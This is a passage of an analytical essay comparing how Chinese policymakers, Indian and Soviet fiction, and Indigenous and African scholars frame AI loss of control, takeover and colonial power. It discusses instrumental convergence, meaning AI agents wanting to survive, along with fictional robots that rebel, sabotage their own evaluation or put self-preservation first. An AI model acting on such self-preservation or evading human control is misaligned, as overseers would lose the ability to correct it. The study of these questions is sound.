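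The drafters connect the struggle for control with self-awareness, as Zeng does in his interview, but many English-language researchers consider self-awareness unnecessary. The British-Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). This is instrumental convergence, and it applies even to a system with no inner life. An inspector who looked only for signs of consciousness could therefore miss a dangerous system that wasn't conscious.

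Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written by the military lawyer Li Qiang for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Li proposes a definition that applies when an AI system does not pursue the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively supervise it or intervene. This report calls the first situation misalignment and reserves "loss of control" for the second.

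Li also borrows two tests from international law for deciding whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and helps plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered a particular act. If lawyers applied these tests to AI, a company that built and directed a system could have overall control of it without having ordered a particular harmful act.

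Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists obtain through an AI system that remains obedient. A search for the phrase in Chinese policy papers would therefore find discussions of breakdowns and terrorism as well as takeover, and counting the results would exaggerate how often officials discuss takeover.

The framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer expect it to guide technical standards and perhaps regulations, since work on the standards for the first version began within months. They believe it is aimed mainly at Chinese agencies and companies, which makes it better evidence of what Chinese experts think than a diplomatic statement would be. But most of China's binding AI rules so far concern politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer conclude that the government still gives more weight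 to development than to risk.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, during an international AI summit in Paris, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up.

CnAISDA's resemblance to the British institute is limited. The British institute began with an annual budget of £50 million and has more than a hundred staff, who test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and government-backed research centres, some of which test AI systems themselves. Its address is at Tsinghua, and its main job is to represent China in discussions abroad. Fu said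 that it had government support, but it is unclear which department provides it.

At the launch, the association called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. On this point the Chinese association was closer to the original British and American institutes than the French and Indian ones were.

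The China AI Safety and Development Association puts safety first in its English name and development first in its Chinese one. Singer and colleagues suggest this may reflect different audiences. They think the association's leading experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe, while the government probably supports it mostly to have a place in international discussions.

### Statements by China's leaders

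Chinese diplomats and leaders have also spoken of AI escaping control. At the Security Council meeting that Zeng briefed, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. The South China Morning Post reports that the United States used the same meeting to warn against using AI for censorship and repression. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring and emergency response systems.

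President Xi Jinping made the most authoritative statement of 2026 when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to ensure that AI always stays under human control. In the published excerpts, he did not explain how humans might lose control, so his words could cover a power failure as well as a takeover.

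These remarks by Zhang and Xi appear in a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI chose statements that show China's willingness to cooperate, so readers can't use the memo to judge how often Chinese officials talk about control compared with growth. Some details also need checking. For example, the memo dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, but CnAISDA launched in Paris four months earlier.

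Its extracts can also make a speaker's position seem simpler than it is. In a 2024 extract, Zeng predicts that a superintelligence will see humans as humans see ants. The next sentence describes what "many people believe" about competition for resources and danger to human survival, and he doesn't say there whether he agrees. His speech to the Security Council is much better evidence of his own view.

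### Dong Ting's critique of existential-risk language

Two days before the release of version 2.0, China Daily published an essay that treats warnings about AI as part of a contest for power. Dong (2025), *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, opens with Hinton's speech in Shanghai. Dong Ting writes that experts from many countries nodded gravely, but the countries went back to competing as soon as the conference was over. Dong asks why, if the danger were truly existential, even the wish to survive could not unite them.

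According to Dong, scientists can measure a nuclear blast or the warming of the climate, but nobody can yet prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest risk from AI is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover or something unforeseen. Dong argues that this uncertainty lets governments and companies promote the definition of risk that suits them, and that whoever gets a definition accepted as scientific consensus gains influence over markets and rules.

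Dong's first example is American talk of existential risk from "frontier models", the most advanced AI systems. Silicon Valley makes most of these systems, so talking about frontier models makes its companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. A country without such systems would have little say. Dong applies the same reasoning to others. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits its experience in regulating data. OpenAI and Anthropic each stress the safety problems they are best at solving, and computer scientists, philosophers and economists all describe the danger in ways that make their own profession important.

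According to Dong, China prefers to call AI safety a "global public good". Economists use "public good" for something that benefits everyone and that nobody can easily be kept from enjoying, such as clean air. If safe AI is a public good, a few rich countries should not control it, and poorer countries should help make the rules. Dong openly describes this position as a challenge to Western dominance.

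Dong argues that people construct descriptions of risk, but doesn't conclude that the risks are imaginary, and still considers technical research and emergency plans essential. Dong considers a single global agreement unachievable and unnecessary, and would let different systems of governance compete and learn from one another. Dong also thinks the public should learn to recognise the interests behind each warning and be "neither paralyzed by doomsday prophecies nor seduced by technological utopias".

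The essay is persuasive about motives, since an American company does gain if governments believe that only it can make powerful AI safe. But a warning that benefits the person giving it can still be true, and Dong offers no argument against the claim that advanced AI could escape control. The failure to cooperate also proves little, since the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons while knowing what they could do.

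Dong's description of the United States was also partly out of date. Seven months earlier in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. By September 2025, warnings of existential risk came more from certain American companies and scientists than from the American government. Yao and Zeng gave such warnings too, and theirs can hardly be explained by a wish to help Silicon Valley.

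Calling AI safety a public good is compatible with fearing takeover, because the term indicates who should pay for safety and help govern it but doesn't specify the dangers. Xue Lan led the drafting of a 2024 Chinese paper on AI safety as a global public good, and he has also signed warnings about extreme risks. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* shows that Western and Chinese scientists also used the phrase "global public good" in a joint statement from Venice that year.

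### Foreign influence and independent argument

Much of the Chinese concern developed in close contact with researchers who write in English. Yao taught at American universities until 2004. In October 2023 he and Zhang Yaqin, another Tsinghua scientist, founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell, a British scientist working in California. The group has met five times, most recently in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Yao, Zhang and Xue also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warns of an irreversible loss of human control.

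The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute that belongs to CnAISDA, acknowledged in a 2024 report on AI risk that it had drawn widely on international experience. Singer and colleagues consider CnAISDA an example of how ideas about AI safety spread from one political system to another. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, takes his definition of existential risk from English-language philosophy but turns to *The Wandering Earth* for a picture of countries cooperating to survive.

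Chinese concern about AI began before the dialogues and the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. Singer and colleagues trace worries about catastrophe among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s, and in 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. The foreign meetings therefore strengthened a concern that already existed. Foreign ideas may still have influenced Chinese scientists before those meetings, because they read English-language research.

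The arguments are a better guide than their dates to whether Chinese scientists reached their views independently. Yao's point about missing guarantees comes from theoretical computer science, which is the same in every country. Zeng's suggestion that survival may depend on how people treat other species is harder to find in the standard English-language case for AI risk, which is mainly about how to build and test machines.

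Some Chinese authors also argue for caution in the party's vocabulary. In a 2025 article, Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains officials, drew on "bottom-line thinking", a party term for preparing for the worst case. Weng wants regulators to plan for an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, with safety thresholds, backup systems and protection for later generations. The argument relies little on stories about rebellious machines.

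## India and the Soviet Union: servants whose conduct depends on their masters

China's leaders want AI to stay under human control at all times, but in many Indian and Soviet robot stories, human control causes the trouble because the wrong person has it. The robots are mostly servants, and one that rescues people can become a killer under a new master.

### *Enthiran* and the red chip

The Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), directed by Shankar and released abroad as *Robot*, was the most expensive Indian film made up to that time and the highest-earning Indian film of its year. The star Rajinikanth plays both the scientist Vaseegaran and Chitti, the robot that Vaseegaran spends ten years developing for the Indian Army. Chitti begins as a very strong and capable servant without feelings. He helps Vaseegaran's girlfriend, Sana, in an exam and protects her from a gang on a train.

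The army will take Chitti only if an institute run by Vaseegaran's old mentor, Professor Bohra, certifies the robot. Bohra has secretly agreed to make military robots for terrorists, but he cannot get his own to work and needs Chitti's design. At the test, he gives Chitti commands so quickly that the robot attacks Vaseegaran, and the committee rejects Chitti as dangerous.

To restore Chitti's reputation, Vaseegaran sends him into a burning building. Chitti saves the people inside, but he carries one woman out naked in front of television cameras. She runs away in shame, and a lorry kills her. This is misalignment on a small scale and without ill will, because Chitti does what his maker asked but neither of them has considered what the woman would want.

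Vaseegaran then has a month to teach Chitti about human emotions. He knows he has succeeded when he insults Chitti and the robot gets angry. Chitti later delivers a baby after a difficult labour, and even Bohra approves him. But when Sana thanks him with a kiss, he falls in love with her. She and Vaseegaran tell him that a machine and a human cannot be a couple. Bohra encourages him to see Vaseegaran as an enemy, and Chitti deliberately fails the army's evaluation. Vaseegaran hacks him apart with an axe and has the pieces thrown on a rubbish dump.

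Bohra has Chitti rebuilt and adds a red chip that removes the robot's moral restraints. Chitti abducts Sana from her wedding, kills several police officers and seizes the institute. When Bohra tries to control him, Chitti kills him too. He then manufactures hundreds of armed copies of himself, which inflict heavy losses on the army. This is a rebellion narrative, but Chitti's aims are domestic, since he wants Sana and a child who is part machine. Vaseegaran finally paralyses him with an electromagnetic field, orders the copies to destroy themselves and removes the chip, which makes Chitti kind again.

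A court then holds Vaseegaran responsible and sentences him to death, but clears him after Chitti plays a recording of Bohra installing the chip. The judges still consider the technology too dangerous and order Chitti's destruction. Chitti takes himself apart while apologising and saying goodbye. In 2030 a student at a museum asks Chitti's head why he was decommissioned, and the head replies that he started to think.

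The recording proves Bohra's guilt but doesn't explain the whole revolt. Chitti had already tried to kiss Sana and sabotaged his own evaluation before Bohra installed the chip. Vaseegaran had given him the feelings behind both acts, then destroyed him for acting on them. The chip removed the limits on what Chitti would do to get what he already wanted. It also led to Bohra's death, because without scruples Chitti had no particular reason to spare him.

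Emotion is both a safeguard and a danger in *Enthiran*, because Chitti needs it to understand people but it also makes him jealous. The Bengali film-maker and science fiction writer Satyajit Ray had explored emotion in robots decades earlier. In *Imagining AI*, Upamanyu Pablo Mukherjee argues that Ray used robots' emotions to question a European assumption that intelligence and reason go together. Ray also imagined a robot's revolt, in a story where an Indian scientist's robot, Robu, saves him from a German robot that has locked up its maker and taken his place.

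### Hollywood, Indian cinema and the *Ramayana*

Shankar hired Legacy Effects, an American studio, to make the animatronic robots, and Yuen Woo-ping, who had worked on the *Matrix* films, to coordinate the stunts. Chitti's identical copies resemble Agent Smith, the program that multiplies itself in the *Matrix* sequels, and the corrupted Chitti wears a leather jacket like the Terminator's. But Shankar first proposed the story to Rajinikanth in 1996, three years before *The Matrix*, so the American film probably influenced the spectacle more than the basic plot.

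Other features come from Indian cinema. Popular films there have long cast one star in two roles, which suits a story about a man and the robot he made in his own likeness. Songs and a love triangle take up much of the three hours. The abduction of Sana also has a precedent in the *Ramayana*, the Sanskrit epic in which the demon king Ravana carries off Sita, Rama's wife. In another Hindu myth, the god Shiva grants the demon Bhasmasura the power to turn anyone to ash by touching their head, and the demon immediately tries it on Shiva. Bohra's death follows the same pattern, though the resemblance doesn't prove that Shankar had the myth in mind.

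The Hindi film *Ra.One* (2011) draws openly on myth, and its villain's name is a pun on Ravana. Because his son prefers villains to heroes, a computer game designer creates an unbeatable villain that can learn. The villain escapes into the real world, kills the designer and hunts the boy, who had left a game against him unfinished. The game's hero, G.One, whose name sounds like the Hindi word for life, follows to protect the boy. In the final fight the villain splits into ten, one for each of Ravana's heads. He is a better example of misalignment than Chitti because nobody has corrupted him and he is still trying to win the game.

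Shankar's sequel, *2.0* (2018), moves the blame further from the machine. An ornithologist who believes that radiation from phone masts is killing birds takes his own life. His spirit takes control of the city's mobile phones and uses them to attack the people he holds responsible. The authorities need Chitti, the robot the court condemned, so Vaseegaran rebuilds him. When the kind version fails, another robot puts the red chip back, and the ruthless version saves the city. The chip that caused a massacre in the first film now protects people because Chitti is on the right side.

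Three hit films in two languages cannot represent Indian cinema, let alone Indian opinion. However, *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) found distinctive narratives among the Indian public.

### Soviet robots at home and abroad

In Soviet fiction, the master was often an economic system. Anton Pervushin, a Russian science fiction writer, describes three trends in his chapter of *Imagining AI*, according to Oxford University Press. In some stories, intelligent machines are cheap labour and become the new proletariat. In others, the bourgeoisie uses machines to suppress and exploit human workers. In the third group, society makes the machines acquire emotions and learn its laws and taboos. Pervushin concludes that these trends eventually produced two stereotypes, the evil robot and the funny robot.

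The film *Loss of Sensation* (1935) is a clear example of the evil kind. Jim Ripple, an engineer in a capitalist country, wants to make work easier and invents a robot that never needs rest. The capitalists first want the robots to replace their workers, then turn them into a squad to kill protesters, according to Gateway to Russia's *8 Soviet movies about robots that you can watch for free online*. The robots have "RUR" on their chests, but unlike Čapek's, they have no minds and are operated by remote control. When the workers capture the controls, they turn the robots on the soldiers.

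A Soviet schoolboy, Vadim Matskevich, decided to build a robot after seeing the film *Loss of Sensation*. According to Gateway to Russia's *What were the first Soviet robots like?*, officials gave him tinplate and ball bearings, and his robot, which was 1.2 metres tall and could follow eight commands, went to the 1937 international exposition in Paris. A film about killer robots did not necessarily make people afraid of robots, and if Matskevich took its politics seriously, he had no reason to fear one in a socialist country.

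*Planet of the Storms* (1962) has a less sinister foreign robot, John, who accompanies an American scientist on a mostly Soviet expedition to Venus. In *What Would Make a Robot Sad?*, Serada calls him a comical defender of capitalism who ends up serving Soviet science. John is also dangerous because his design, unlike Asimov's laws, evidently does not rank a robot's own survival below human life. While he carries two men through a stream of lava, his self-preservation system tries to throw them off to save him.

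Soviet audiences saw friendlier robots at home. The Appendix's *Friendly Robots of the Soviet Union* (2014) describes a robot in aluminium armour that greeted visitors to the electrification pavilion at a Moscow exhibition park in 1959. It told them it could do little except turn, walk and talk under radio control. Open Culture's *Illustrations from the Soviet Children’s Book Your Name?* (2019) shows a 1979 picture book's robots painting, playing music and boiling water.

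Elektronik is probably the best-loved Soviet robot, and the title of Pervushin's chapter, "Boys from a Suitcase", alludes to Yevgeny Veltistov's 1964 novel about him. In the 1979 television film, Elektronik escapes from his maker's laboratory and meets Sergey, the schoolboy he was built to resemble. He takes Sergey's place at school and hopes to become a real boy. A gang of foreign-looking criminals plans to use his abilities to steal paintings from museums. He is equally capable at school and at theft, so what he does depends on whether schoolchildren or thieves direct him. Grablevsky (2026) considers the characters' confidence in scientific progress the film's most Soviet trait.

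Werther, in the children's series *Visitor from the Future* (1985), is closer to a colleague than a servant. He looks after the collection at the Institute of Time in the Moscow of 2084, writes poems about the senior researcher he loves and complains that nobody needs him. His human colleagues resent his insistence on procedure and ignore his wish that they come back one at a time. Like a collective partner, he has a recognised place in a shared institution and duties to it, but his colleagues neglect their duties to him. He doesn't rebel, though he breaks the rules once to give a boy from 1984 a day in the future. He later dies protecting children from space pirates.

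In Soviet fiction, foreign robots weren't the only dangerous ones. In Anatoly Dneprov's story "Siema" (1958), a Soviet engineer builds a machine that improves itself and becomes so curious about how he works that it tries to dissect him. In the Strugatsky brothers' "Spontaneous Reflex", published the same year, a robot in a Soviet laboratory gets bored and wanders out, frightening everyone it meets until its makers switch it off. Both stories show people losing control of machines under socialism, but neither machine does serious damage.

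Dneprov set his stories about the worst machines abroad. In "Crabs on the Island" (1958), a weapons inventor with a foreign name releases metal crabs that build copies of themselves from scrap metal. He hopes competition among them will produce an ideal weapon for destroying an enemy's equipment. When the scrap runs out, the crabs eat one another, and the largest kills the inventor for the metal in his teeth. The foreign setting suggests that militarism is responsible, but a socialist laboratory running the same experiment would have had the same problem, because even a better master could not have reasoned with the crabs.

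### Ideology and censorship

This contrast fits communist parties' claim that technology would make workers the playthings of the ruling class under capitalism but free them from drudgery under socialism. Belshaw discusses the claim in *What can dreams of a communist robot utopia teach us*, drawing on an essay by the historian Victor Petrov. A writer who accepted it would expect the same robot to be a threat in a capitalist country and a help in a socialist one.

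Journalists applied the theory to real computers. In 1950, after *Time* magazine put an American computer on its cover, Boris Agapov, the science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, mocked the capitalists' dream of obedient robots, according to an essay reposted by Strategic Study India (2015). He argued that robots would lack workers' class consciousness and would not refuse, as soldiers can, to fight for the bourgeoisie. Agapov worried about machines that would never disobey, which is almost the reverse of the fear in *The Terminator*.

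Censorship also limited what writers could publish. *How Nauchnaia Fantastika Was Made* (Schwartz, 2017) shows that literary critics of the 1920s distrusted science fiction because it grew out of popular adventure stories. Under Stalin the genre had to concentrate on near-future marvels such as radar and better tractors, according to *Andrei Platonov's Literalization of Reality* (2024). Censors kept Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, a novel about a state that runs its citizens like parts of a machine, out of print in the Soviet Union until 1988. Later film-makers had more freedom, but Serada notes that bureaucracy was probably the only feature of the state that the regime let people criticise from within, which may be why Werther's troubles are with paperwork.

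Ideology and censorship are hard to separate in the finished works. An author may have put a murderous robot in America out of conviction, or because an editor would have rejected a murderous Soviet one. The scarcity of serious robot revolts in Soviet settings is therefore good evidence of what the state would print and film, but it does little to show that Soviet citizens never imagined them.

Even the scientists who promoted AI played down the idea that machines could think. In 1986 Germogen Pospelov, the main organiser of Soviet AI research, told the Academy of Sciences that AI in the literal sense did not exist and never would. *Soviet scientific programme on AI* notes that he was then arguing for more AI research to keep up with the capitalist countries.

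Politics explains the Soviet pattern better than religion does. Soviet robots differ from American ones even though Russia has a long Orthodox Christian history, which counts against the idea that Christian beliefs about the soul make people fear thinking machines. The pattern followed the boundary between economic systems, and it changed within a few years. In the early 1950s official publications condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a pseudoscience. By 1958, after Stalin's death and the rehabilitation of cybernetics, Dneprov and the Strugatskys could write about thinking machines in Soviet laboratories. Religious attitudes could hardly have changed so fast. But several of the friendliest Soviet robots come from works for children, and American children's films have gentle robots too, so genre explains part of the difference.

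### Owners in *R.U.R.*

Stories from outside India and the Soviet Union also blame the robots' owners. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the managers keep selling robots for profit, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* reads the play as a comment on slavery, class and social revolution. Alexei Tolstoy's Russian adaptation, *Riot of the Machines* (1924), made the connection with class plainer by calling the robots "workers". Many Hollywood films also blame companies, including *RoboCop* (1987), in which a company's police robot shoots an employee during a demonstration.

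The stories differ more in what would have prevented the disaster. In *Loss of Sensation* the robots become useful as soon as the workers control them, and in *Enthiran* Chitti becomes good again as soon as Vaseegaran removes the chip. Čapek offers no such remedy, since his rebels obey no human. A workers' government that took over Rossum's factory would have faced the same demand for cheap labour and the same unpredictable machines.

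## Indigenous and African accounts: AI as kin and AI as foreign rule

In many Indian and Soviet robot stories, the remedy is to give the robot a better master. Four Indigenous artists and scholars in North America and Hawaiʻi reject the master-servant relationship and propose treating AI as a relative. Critics of what they call algorithmic colonization worry more about AI's masters, which in much of the world are foreign companies or states. Both groups write essays and research papers rather than popular fiction, and they speak for themselves, not for all Indigenous or African people.

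### Kinship with machines

*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) responds to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ito had warned against treating people as tools and praised guidelines for designing AI around human well-being. Lewis and colleagues think this still puts humans at the centre. They want to find a place for machines among the relations that many Indigenous peoples recognise, which include animals, plants, rocks and winds. They take their idea of respect from the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who says that people should discipline themselves to act responsibly towards other forms of life and seek agreements that suit both sides.

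Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, starts from the story of Hāloa, the stillborn son of the sky father. Taro, the staple food of Hawaiians, grows from his buried body. His younger brother has the same name, and the elder brother, as taro, feeds him and every later generation. Kinship in this story comes from descent and nourishment. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at the table when they eat poi, or pounded taro. Arista suggests writing AI as ʻĀIna, a play on the Hawaiian word for land, so that people will treat it as they treat whatever feeds them. They would owe it care and be humble enough to learn from it.

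Arista's standard is *pono*, a right balance that people judge by the health of the land and its inhabitants together. She argues that if AI is only a tool or slave, it adds to the wealth and *mana*, or power, of its developers and gives nothing back. This upsets relations among people as well as between people and machines, even if no machine ever objects. But taro has fed Hawaiians for centuries and an AI system may nourish nobody, so her argument works better as a standard for builders than as a description of the AI that companies now sell.

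Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree artist, starts from the grammar of Plains Cree, whose speakers class everything as animate or inanimate. A record player is animate but a television is not, and certain toys become animate while a child is playing with them. Neither class is superior, and both belong to *wahkohtowin*, the circle of kinship, so a machine does not need a human-like mind to be part of it.

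Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, whether people could accept AI as kin. Goulet immediately worked out how to address it, with one word for a younger sibling and another for an older sister. He would accept an AI as kin himself, but it would not have the same claims as a human relative, just as he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

When Pechawis raised the idea at a dinner with mostly Native friends in early 2018, most opposed it, some vehemently. One guest later wrote that AI was already an "exploitative, capitalist technology". Pechawis thinks such fears are well grounded, but he still believes that the machines are kin in the Cree understanding.

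He fears very powerful AI systems that work for governments and corporations and act on the values behind the genocide of Indigenous peoples and the destruction of the environment. He is "not worried about rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet to destroy humanity," as in *The Terminator*. Solving misalignment would not address his fear, because the systems he describes could do exactly what their makers want. His fear would apply even in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, in which a few officials and executives command obedient AI.

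Pechawis would like Indigenous programmers to build AI on their own values, but he notes that Indigenous people make up only 5% of the population in Canada and 2% in the United States. He therefore also imagines teaching self-aware AI systems the Cree language and perhaps inviting some of them to sacred ceremonies. Like Yi Zeng, he hopes that a powerful AI will learn to treat people well from the people around it. But an AI could learn a people's values thoroughly without adopting them.

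Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, argues that a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the stones and mines its hardware comes from, and that people's duties begin there. She does not ask which machines are intelligent enough to deserve a relationship. In Lakota cosmology, people can draw out the spirits in other beings but cannot create them, and no being can give itself a spirit. This rules out the common plots in which a machine wakes by itself or an inventor gives it life, though a machine might already contain spirits from elsewhere. Kite's grandfather speaks of stones as ancestors who know things and want to help people. The priest who held funerals for robot dogs in Japan also thought that all things have a bit of soul, but he was concerned with how owners part from them.

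Kite draws on the *huŋká*, a ceremony in which the Lakota make two people kin, to explain what relatives owe each other. She quotes advice that anyone who wants to take part should give away all his possessions. The ceremony is for humans, but she takes from it the principle that both sides of a relationship must give. Slavery is the opposite of this, and she argues that nobody is safe from it if a way of thinking allows even one object to be enslaved. Somebody then has to decide who counts as an object, and Lewis and colleagues point out that their own peoples were once declared non-human by scientists and preachers.

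In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, Helena defends the robots because she suspects they have souls. The managers can answer her by denying that they do, but that answer would not work against Kite. The masters in the play suffer when their slaves revolt, whereas Lewis and colleagues believe slavery debases the master even if the slave never rebels.

A machine that is kin in this sense is a collective partner. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) questions whether AI can be one. People may misapply norms that developed between humans, so it matters whether an AI system actually has needs and interests or can feel attachment. The paper also draws on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others, and asks whether AI can meaningfully take part in such relationships.

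Kite considers the question of who qualifies as kin irrelevant because everything is already connected. But she also treats reciprocity as essential, which makes the question partly relevant again. Taro, stones and software can all give people something without having human minds, but a chatbot may also win its owner's loyalty for the company that sells it. *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology* (2025) shares Kite's view, describing humans, other living beings and technologies as bound by kinship and mutual responsibility. It adds that designers should build on Indigenous knowledge from the start instead of consulting communities afterwards.

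### What the position paper asks of builders

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), by the working group of the same name, came out of two workshops that Arista, Lewis and Kite helped organise on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu in 2019. Thirty-five people accepted invitations, most of them from Indigenous communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. "Protocol" here means the customs by which people begin and maintain a relationship, whether with a grandparent or with the wind. The group wants people who build AI to see that they are creating a relationship as well as a product.

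The group's seven guidelines ask builders to:

- design each system with a particular community, and make it respond to local needs
- have the system reflect how humans and non-humans depend on one another
- make it accountable to that community before anyone else
- base rules about the use, role and rights of AI on the community's own protocols
- recognise that all technology expresses somebody's culture
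- avoid harm at every stage, from mining the materials to returning them to the earth
- let communities control how others collect and use their data

Under the guidelines, each community decides what place AI should have in its circle, so Pechawis's dinner guests could follow them while refusing to call a machine a relative. The guidelines cover who sets a system's purpose and who bears its burdens. They include no method for detecting a hidden goal, so a community could follow all seven and still end up with a misaligned system.

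One all-Indigenous team at the workshops spent five days trying to put the values into practice in Hua Kiʻi, an app that recognises objects and gives the Hawaiian words for them. The team had to use tools made by outsiders: digital dictionaries with flaws from the colonial period, and existing software that assumed non-Indigenous ways of using language.

The same paper contains a less gentle vision of Indigenous AI. In a short story by Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer, Hawaiʻi has regained its independence and requires visitors to carry an AI guide called Kuanoʻo. The guide teaches them Hawaiian history, penalises them for speaking languages other than Hawaiian in most public settings, and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour. The state uses this AI to govern visitors, who might not feel like kin. Chipato and Chandler warn that hopeful decolonial,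 Indigenous and Black futures can slip back into familiar forms of governance and discipline. They are not discussing Running Wolf's story, but it shows how that could happen.

### Algorithmic colonization

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist from Ethiopia, makes the best-known African argument in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), which compares Western technology companies with colonial powers. Colonial governments took control by force, whereas the companies do it by owning the systems people use to communicate, borrow and do business. She thinks both want wealth and influence over how a society works.

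Concerns about foreign rule extend to control of data. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images. Birhane objects that the company made itself an authority on where Africans live while presenting the project as humanitarian aid. Data can also give companies power over individuals. Lending apps in Kenya judge borrowers by their phone records, including their browsing history and location, and two of the most prominent apps, Branch and Tala, are based in California.

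Dependence makes this control hard to escape. Birhane cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, which leaves local programmers to write add-ons for foreign products. The more a country imports, the less it can build for itself, so it has to keep importing. In Digital Earth's *Break the Digital Monoculture*, Kanta Dihal says that even donated technology can leave recipients dependent and in a kind of debt. She adds that colonisers suppressed local stories and replaced them with their own, which helps explain why people almost everywhere know the Terminator.

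Birhane's account does not involve machines rebelling against people. She rejects the idea that AI is godlike and learns independently of its makers, and insists that "people create, control, and are responsible for any system." This claim is weaker than her evidence about companies, because people can be responsible for a system they cannot control. She does not reject AI itself, and praises a Kenyan team's program for detecting disease in cassava plants.

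Some of her examples also involve African governments. Kenya's government owns 35% of Safaricom, the telecoms company whose profits she criticises, and planned the national biometric identity scheme that she fears will exclude minorities. Kenya's High Court delayed that scheme in 2020. Outside companies may greatly influence Kenyan life, but Kenyan institutions could still stop a system, which they could not do after an AI takeover.

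Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) offer a more general theory in *Decolonial AI*. Two of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so this criticism came partly from inside the industry. The three researchers borrow the term "coloniality" for the patterns of power that survive after colonies become independent. They distinguish metropoles, the centres of power, from the peripheries subject to their decisions, and suggest that technology companies are metropoles today.

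"Decolonial AI" describes three ways in which AI can continue colonial patterns. In algorithmic oppression, automated decisions reproduce an existing hierarchy, as when predictive policing learns from discriminatory arrests. In algorithmic exploitation, companies benefit unfairly from people with little protection. The paper's examples include the low pay of workers who label data and Cambridge Analytica's testing of its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because their data laws were weaker than Britain's. In algorithmic dispossession, rules concentrate power or assets among a small group.

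The last of these comes closest to a loss of self-government. Mohamed and colleagues quote a prediction by Kai-Fu Lee, the co-author of *AI 2041*, that most developing countries will have to bargain with China or the United States, whichever supplies their AI, and become its economic dependents. Poorer countries had too little say in a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit, but India, Indonesia and South Africa were still able to refuse to sign it. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn that dividing the world into metropole and periphery can oversimplify people's lives.

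Later work names more outside powers. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) describes American and Chinese activity in Africa as "something of a digital land grab". It points to Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, and to Chinese laws that could make companies share African users' information with the government. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) finds concern in both Latin America and Africa about a return to colonial extraction and dependence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) extends the argument to AI testing, where people can take part without having any power over the process. Its counterexample is Masakhane, an African-led research community that controls its own work.

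Buying local infrastructure may not solve the problem. AI companies now sell governments "sovereign" clouds and language models, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that this can reduce self-rule to whatever a supplier can sell. *Sovereign AI* (2025) is less pessimistic and treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, in which countries trade some independence for the benefits of openness. On that view, a country can import a model without submitting to foreign rule, and what matters is how easily it could do without the model.

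### Whose world is ending?

Warnings that AI could end the world belong to a larger literature on human extinction. In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask whose world its writers expect to end. They argue that these writers claim to protect humanity but are really concerned with "securing white futures", and they recommend Black and Indigenous visions of the future instead.

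The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Powys Whyte argues that Indigenous peoples now live in conditions their ancestors would have thought apocalyptic, as Novara Media's *Extinction Isn't the Worst That Can Happen* reports. Colonisation destroyed the ecosystems, knowledge and communities their ways of life depended on. According to a summary in the ISEA Archives, the scholar Kim TallBear similarly sees some peoples as "already post-apocalyptic survivors". Writers who present societal collapse as new therefore leave out the people with the most experience of it.

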